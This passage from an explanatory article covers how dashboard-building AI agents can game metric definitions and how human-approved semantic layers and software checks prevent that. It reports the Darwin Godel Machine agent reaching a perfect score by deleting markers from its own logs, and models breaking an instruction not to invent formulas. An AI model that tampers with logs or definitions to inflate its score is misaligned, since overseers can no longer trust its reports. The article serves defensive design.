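  if_no_data: show a gap
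  replaces: bug_fix_time (deprecated)
  version: 1.0.0
  owner: head of support tools
  code: metrics/fixed_bug_open_time.py
```

The panel should link to this entry and to the code. Similarly, GROUND returns every answer with its query, the definitions it used and the filters it applied. Readers who doubt the number can tell the owner. None of the naming guides or benchmarks measured whether listing an owner or adding links helps people find more errors.

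### Separate control

An agent that can edit a metric's definition can improve its own score by editing it. The team should therefore let the agent read the definitions and propose changes, but only a person should be able to approve them. The same applies to the scoring code and its known-answer tests, which a new metric should have to pass before release.

Ai's system enforces this separation strictly. The model chooses from a list of approved metrics and relationships that the software assembles for each question. The model can't name a table or rewrite a filter, and the software rejects any choice not on the list.

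Results from GROUND also favor software checks over instructions. Across four models and three runs each, no final query lacked a required filter, but the models sometimes broke the instruction not to invent formulas. The filter result is partly expected, because Pillai scored the queries with the same checks that GROUND uses to correct them. Still, it shows that a check can work for a weak model as well as a strong one. Llama 3.3 70B answered only 25 percent of the difficult questions correctly, but none of its final queries with GROUND lacked a required filter.

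A protected formula can still give a misleading result if the agent controls the records that go into it. The agent in the *Darwin Godel Machine* experiment got its perfect score by removing markers from its own logs, which would have worked even with locked scoring code. The records should come from a program the agent can't change, such as the one that hands out tasks and runs the tests. Someone other than the agent should also choose which approved metrics appear on the panel, or the agent could show only the flattering ones.

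People can misuse definitions as well. Kim and colleagues warn that a team that tunes its semantic layer against a benchmark may gradually write the expected answers into the descriptions. Accuracy on the benchmark then rises while the layer gets worse at new questions. They recommend reviewing changes to the layer the way teams review changes to code.

### The price

A document of definitions adds little overhead. In Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test, it added between about 2,400 and 4,200 tokens (short pieces of text) to each question and changed the response time by less than two seconds. GROUND used about five times as many tokens as a model that saw only the tables, and took 7.8 seconds per question compared with 6.1. Most of the extra tokens are the definitions, which stay the same between questions, so storing them for reuse should reduce the overhead.

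The larger burden is probably people's time. If an agent adds two metrics every working day and a careful review takes half an hour, reviews take five hours a week. A team that can't spare that time will either approve entries without reading them or stop the agent from adding metrics, including useful ones.

Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for figures that have to be right and direct queries for exploration. A team could divide its dashboards the same way. Agents could freely add experimental panels with a visible "unreviewed" label. No alert, combined score or automatic decision could use the numbers from those panels until someone approved a definition. Under that rule, Bob could still have added `retry_depth` in an afternoon, but the false 117 could not have triggered an alert or an automatic decision.
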